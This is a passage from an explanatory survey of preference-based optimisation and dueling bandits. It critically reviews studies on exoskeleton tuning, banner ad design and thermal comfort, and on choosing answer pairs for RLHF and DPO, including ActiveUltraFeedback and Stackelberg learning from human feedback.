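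After the twentieth comparison, the researchers began pairing the final tuned setting with random ones without telling the participants, who preferred the tuned setting 90.7% of the time. The published percentages fit 136 of 150 choices, 30 from each person. A run took about 21 minutes on average, including this test, which leaves roughly 25 seconds of walking per setting. Participants therefore judged how a setting felt at first, which may differ from how it feels after an hour.

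Random settings are also a weak baseline. Participants did not compare their own setting with one tuned for somebody else or for the average wearer, so the 90.7% doesn't show how much personal tuning adds.

The researchers also measured energy use and heart rate in two or three of the participants. The table shows how much the tuned assistance reduced each, compared with wearing no device and with wearing the device switched off.

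| Walk | Energy use, against no device | Energy use, against device off | Heart rate, against no device | Heart rate, against device off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treadmill, 0.6 m/s | 8.6% | 14.5% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| Treadmill, 1.0 m/s | 9.3% | 14.6% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| Treadmill, 1.4 m/s | 13.0% | 15.4% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| Outdoors, 800 metres | 4.5% | 8.6% | 3.3% | 7.4% |

The paper's abstract reports a 14.5% to 15.4% reduction in energy use compared with "unassisted walking", but people in that baseline wore the device switched off, and the saving is smaller compared with walking without it. The sample is also small enough to produce odd results, such as heart-rate figures that imply that, at the fastest speed, wearing the switched-off device was slightly easier on the heart than walking without it.

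These figures don't separate the effect of tuning from that of assistance, since an untuned setting might save energy too. A test of muscle activity in two participants gives more direct evidence about tuning. Peak activity was 19.0% higher with random settings than with tuned ones at 0.6 metres per second, and 22.8% higher at 1.0 metres per second.

The trial builds on earlier work by Tucker and colleagues (2020), who used a Gaussian process to learn which exoskeleton gaits wearers preferred. Liu and colleagues also list two later studies. Lee and colleagues (2023) tuned four settings of an ankle exoskeleton in 50 rounds, using a preference model already trained on other data. Arens and colleagues (2025) tuned two settings of a soft suit that supports the back during lifting, in 12 rounds. The devices and tasks differ too much for the numbers of rounds to show which algorithm is most efficient.

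The 2026 protocol limits fatigue with a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking. It does not mention randomising which setting in each pair the wearer tries first. This could matter because the algorithm explores more when choosing one setting than when choosing the other. If the more exploratory setting always came first, a wearer who favours the most recent setting would bias the search towards less exploratory choices.

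### Banner advertisements

Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design*, worked with 11 professional designers at a Japanese advertising agency. The system showed a designer two colour versions of a banner, the designer picked one, and the system proposed the next pair. Each designer did two tasks of 50 comparisons, one with the new method and one with a baseline. A choice took 4.2 seconds on average, so 50 of them took about three and a half minutes.

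An advertisement also has to attract clicks, and a preliminary study had found no positive correlation between designers' preferences and actual click rates. When the goal is clicks, a designer's taste is a bias tied to the option, so the researchers used outside information from a model trained on past advertisements to predict each design's click rate. Their rule multiplies the expected utility of the better option in a pair, as in qEUBO, by the probability that both designs reach a minimum predicted click rate.

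This multiplication has a weakness, because comparisons determine utilities only up to an added constant. Suppose one pair has an expected best utility of 1.2 and a 50% chance of meeting the click target, while another has 0.5 and 90%. Their products are 0.60 and 0.45, so the rule picks the first pair. If we add 1 to every utility, the products become 1.10 and 1.35, and the rule picks the second pair, although the designer's preferences haven't changed. The model sets the constant by starting from an average utility of zero, a convention that affects how the rule weighs taste against clicks.

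The baseline ignored predicted clicks, and most of the 11 designers preferred how the new system handled them. Seven or nine answered favourably about this, depending on the question, and nine answered favourably about stress. One complained that the baseline had often offered "ridiculously bad" designs.

However, the researchers told the designers to consider only their own taste with the new system, but to consider clicks as well with the baseline. That difference alone could explain the lower effort with the new system. The researchers also told them that the click model had been validated. The study measured the designers' opinions of the system and didn't test whether the finished banners were more attractive or got more clicks.

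In a separate simulation to measure the quality of the search, a program replaced the designer and always chose the banner closer to a hidden target image. The new method came closest to the target, but only when its click model had already been trained on 1,000 random colourings. Otherwise, it performed about as well as the baselines.

### Room temperature and search results

The room-temperature test of POP-BO involved no occupants. Xu and colleagues used the Predicted Mean Vote, a widely used 1970 model of how warm or cold people feel, to assign a comfort value to each combination of air temperature and air speed. A computer then drew the answers from the logistic link. Over 30 simulated runs, qEUBO accumulated almost twice as much regret as POP-BO but recommended slightly better final settings. POP-BO would therefore suit a building where people have to sit through the experiments, while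 qEUBO would suit an empty test room where only the final setting matters.

The paper's case for learning from each occupant's answers is that standard comfort models ignore individual differences. But its test uses one of these models as the ground truth, so it can't show how well the method adapts to individuals. The test also leaves out the time spent waiting for the room to heat, which may be tens of minutes per comparison. At 20 minutes each, the roughly 80 comparisons in a simulated run would take almost 27 hours.

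Search engines, where dueling bandits began, can by contrast collect many comparisons, because many people use them and every query can be a duel. The interleaving studies collected by Chapelle and colleagues used real searchers, and merging the two lists offset their habit of clicking near the top. But those studies tested the method of comparing two rankings. RUCB, an algorithm that chooses which rankings to compare, was tested on 64 ranking rules with simulated clicks. Each part worked well separately, which is encouraging, though real searchers may not click as the simulation assumes.

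Exoskeleton wearers, designers and searchers all chose between options instead of scoring them. Kirschner and Krause's reductions need scores, so they would not have worked in any of these cases.

### A prompt and two answers

DPO, described earlier, trains a language model directly on labellers' choices between two answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model, which scores each answer and predicts the labellers' choices from the scores, usually with the logistic link. The language model is then trained to give answers that score highly.

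In dueling-bandit terms, the two answers are the options and the label is the outcome. The prompt is the context, the information the learner sees before choosing the options. The best answer to one prompt is usually useless for another, so the learner must estimate a utility for each combination of prompt and answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) credits Dudík and colleagues with introducing contextual dueling bandits in 2015. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025), the learner chooses the prompt as well as the two answers, so it can request labels for the prompts where they help most.

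In the theory, the learner can find the best option on a short list by testing. But a prompt has more possible answers than anyone could list, so the learner picks from a handful written by one or more language models, and all of them may be poor.

A neural reward model also replaces the fixed kernel. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) estimates uncertainty only for the roughly 512 parameters in the model's last layer. The earlier layers turn a prompt and an answer into a list of features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. The utility is therefore linear in the features, and the features define a kernel on the answers. But training can change the features too, so guarantees that assume a fixed kernel no longer apply.

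Different people usually label different prompts. This reduces the problem of a single taster remembering earlier answers, but the reward model learns an average of many people's preferences. Regret also matters less because showing a bad answer to a paid labeller does no harm, so the learner can choose pairs purely for their value as training data.

Some theory covers parts of this setting. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove that regret grows like √T for a form of Thompson sampling that compares whole sequences of actions. Their analysis also supports drawing one sequence from the newest version of the model and the other from an older one. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, estimate the utility with a neural network and test the method on synthetic data.

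In the related problem of choosing a prompt, the options are the prompts themselves. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), each duel compares the outputs of two prompts, which is useful when there are no correct answers to check them against. The method looks for a Condorcet winner or, if there is none, a Copeland winner. Even if the judge never errs, the outcome varies because one prompt may work better on some inputs and worse on others. If a prompt gives the better output on 60% of inputs, the rule given earlier for declaring a winner requires about 300 duels.

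### Which pairs are worth labelling?

Cercola and colleagues compared actively selected pairs of answers with random pairs. Their method picks the first answer by Thompson sampling, then picks a second that has a high predicted score, an uncertain chance of winning, or a mixture of both. They used a small language model (70 million parameters), and the labels came from PairRM, an existing reward model, instead of people.

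With 1,400 labels, the reward model trained on active pairs predicted 59.7% of unseen comparisons correctly, compared with 56.1% for random pairs, both averaged over three runs. With 3,500 labels, the figures from a single run were 63.5% and 54.9%. Guessing would give 50%. The active figures are for the best of five settings of the mixture, but all five beat random pairs at both budgets. Judged by these figures alone, 1,400 active labels were more useful than 3,500 random ones, but chance clearly affects the results, because the random method did slightly worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400.

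Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For every prompt, 30 language models from 12 families each write an answer. A group of small neural networks scores the answers, and the spread of their scores serves as the measure of uncertainty. A selection rule then picks two answers, a large language model judges which is better, and the networks learn from the result before the next batch of prompts.

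The researchers tested three dueling-bandit rules: Double Thompson Sampling, MaxMinLCB, and a rule from Saha (2021) that picks the most uncertain pair. They also introduced two rules for finding pairs with a large difference in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer could have the highest probability of beating the other. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling draws two random sets of scores and pairs the best answer under one with the worst under the other.

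Suppose answer A has a predicted score of 2.0 with a margin of error of 0.3, B has 1.8 with the same margin, and C has 0 with a margin of 0.5. The probability that A beats B is then between 0.40 and 0.69, and the probability that A beats C is between 0.77 and 0.94. A and B are the most uncertain pair, and MaxMinLCB also chooses them, with A as leader and B as the strongest challenger. Double Thompson Sampling would usually choose A and B as well. DeltaUCB chooses A and C because 0.94 is the highest upper bound.

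The two new rules gave better training data than the dueling-bandit rules and the simpler methods, both for reward models and for language models trained on the labels. In the best cases they matched or beat earlier methods with one sixth of the labelled data. The dueling-bandit rules were designed to minimise regret, so they end up comparing good answers with each other, while training on preferences seems to work better when one answer is clearly worse.

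*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead recommends labelling pairs that are nearly tied, because these are the most ambiguous. This agrees with the earlier calculation of how much a choice reveals under the logistic link. But the label for a near-tie is close to random, and DPO then pushes the language model towards one answer and away from another that is just as good. Near-ties may therefore be better for estimating utilities precisely, and large gaps for teaching a model what good answers look like. This explanation is incomplete, since large gaps also improved the reward models in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

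The method needs fewer labels but more computing. It generates 30 answers per prompt and leaves 28 of them unlabelled, which makes sense when labels are expensive and computing is cheap. One of the simpler methods needs no labels. It takes one answer from a small model and one from a large model of the same family, and assumes the large model's answer is better. Melikidze and colleagues found that this works well only for DPO, and it is limited to subjects the model family already knows.

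Both experiments measured how many labels were saved when models did the labelling. People are noisier in some ways and disagree with one another, so the savings with human labellers could be larger or smaller. Neither selection rule corrects for bias in the judge. If a judge favours long answers, a reward model trained on that judge's choices will score long answers higher, so a rule that selects pairs with large score gaps may even select pairs that differ greatly in length.

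### Preferences that no single score represents

A reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the score with a model that predicts the winner of each pair, and train a language model to play two roles. The leader answers the prompt. The follower sees the prompt and that answer, and tries to write one people would prefer. The leader is trained to give answers that are hard to improve on.

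The earlier cycle is an example of this if A, B and C are answers instead of ranking rules. 45% of users rank them A, B, C; 20% rank them B, C, A; and 35% rank them C, A, B, so most users prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The ranking a reward model learns then depends on which pairs the labellers compared. A gets the highest score if they compared only A with B and B with C, but B does if they compared only B with C and C with A.

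One alternative is the von Neumann winner, the lottery that shows A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%. An earlier method, Nash learning from human feedback, aims for this lottery. The new method instead gives a definite first answer. Against their strongest opponents, A wins 45% of duels, C wins 35% and B wins 20%, so the leader chooses A. The follower responds to A with C, and if the user asks again, it responds to C with B.

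If users keep asking for new answers until their favourite appears, the leader and follower show 80% of them their favourite within two answers and all of them within three. With independent draws from the lottery, the figures are 56% and 68%. Most of this advantage comes from never repeating an answer. If the lottery skipped answers it had already shown, 73% of users would see their favourite within two answers and all of them within three. A real language model can't skip earlier answers so easily, because it can reword the same answer in many ways. The follower avoids this problem by reading the previous answer before it writes.

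In the main experiment, the researchers trained a preference model on HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 dialogues that people had rated on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. They used the preference model to train a language model with half a billion parameters. The leader's answers beat the original model's 73% of the time and tied with the Nash method's. The follower's revisions beat the original model's answers 80% of the time, the Nash method's 59% of the time and the leader's 60.5% of the time.

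Simply asking a model to improve its answer did not reliably work. A model trained by ordinary RLHF made its answers worse, with revisions that beat the originals only 40% of the time, and the Nash method's revisions won 49% of the time. The trained follower also improved answers from the other models, beating the Nash method's answers in 60% of comparisons. However, the same preference model supplied the training signal and judged the results, with no human comparisons, so these figures measure how well each method satisfied that model.

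A larger experiment used different judges for training and testing. It started from a model with eight billion parameters and tested the trained models on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 picks the better of two answers, and on IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows explicit instructions. The DPO model in the table started from the same model and used the same collection of prompts, but learned from answers and feedback from stronger models.

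| Model | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval wins, unadjusted | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

The follower is well ahead of DPO when the benchmark adjusts for GPT-4's bias towards long answers, but without that adjustment DPO wins more often than either the leader or the follower. Pásztor and colleagues emphasise the adjusted figures, which are the better measure if length has no value of its own.

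The follower was also worse at following explicit instructions. The starting model already had this problem in the follower's role, where its accuracy was 59.9%, perhaps because the follower has to read a longer text. A user who asks for a shorter or more formal answer could get one that is more popular in general but ignores the request.

The follower receives the previous answer but not the reason the user rejected it. In the example with the cycle, it gives C after A even to a user who would have chosen B next. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that future versions could include questions to users about their preferences during use.
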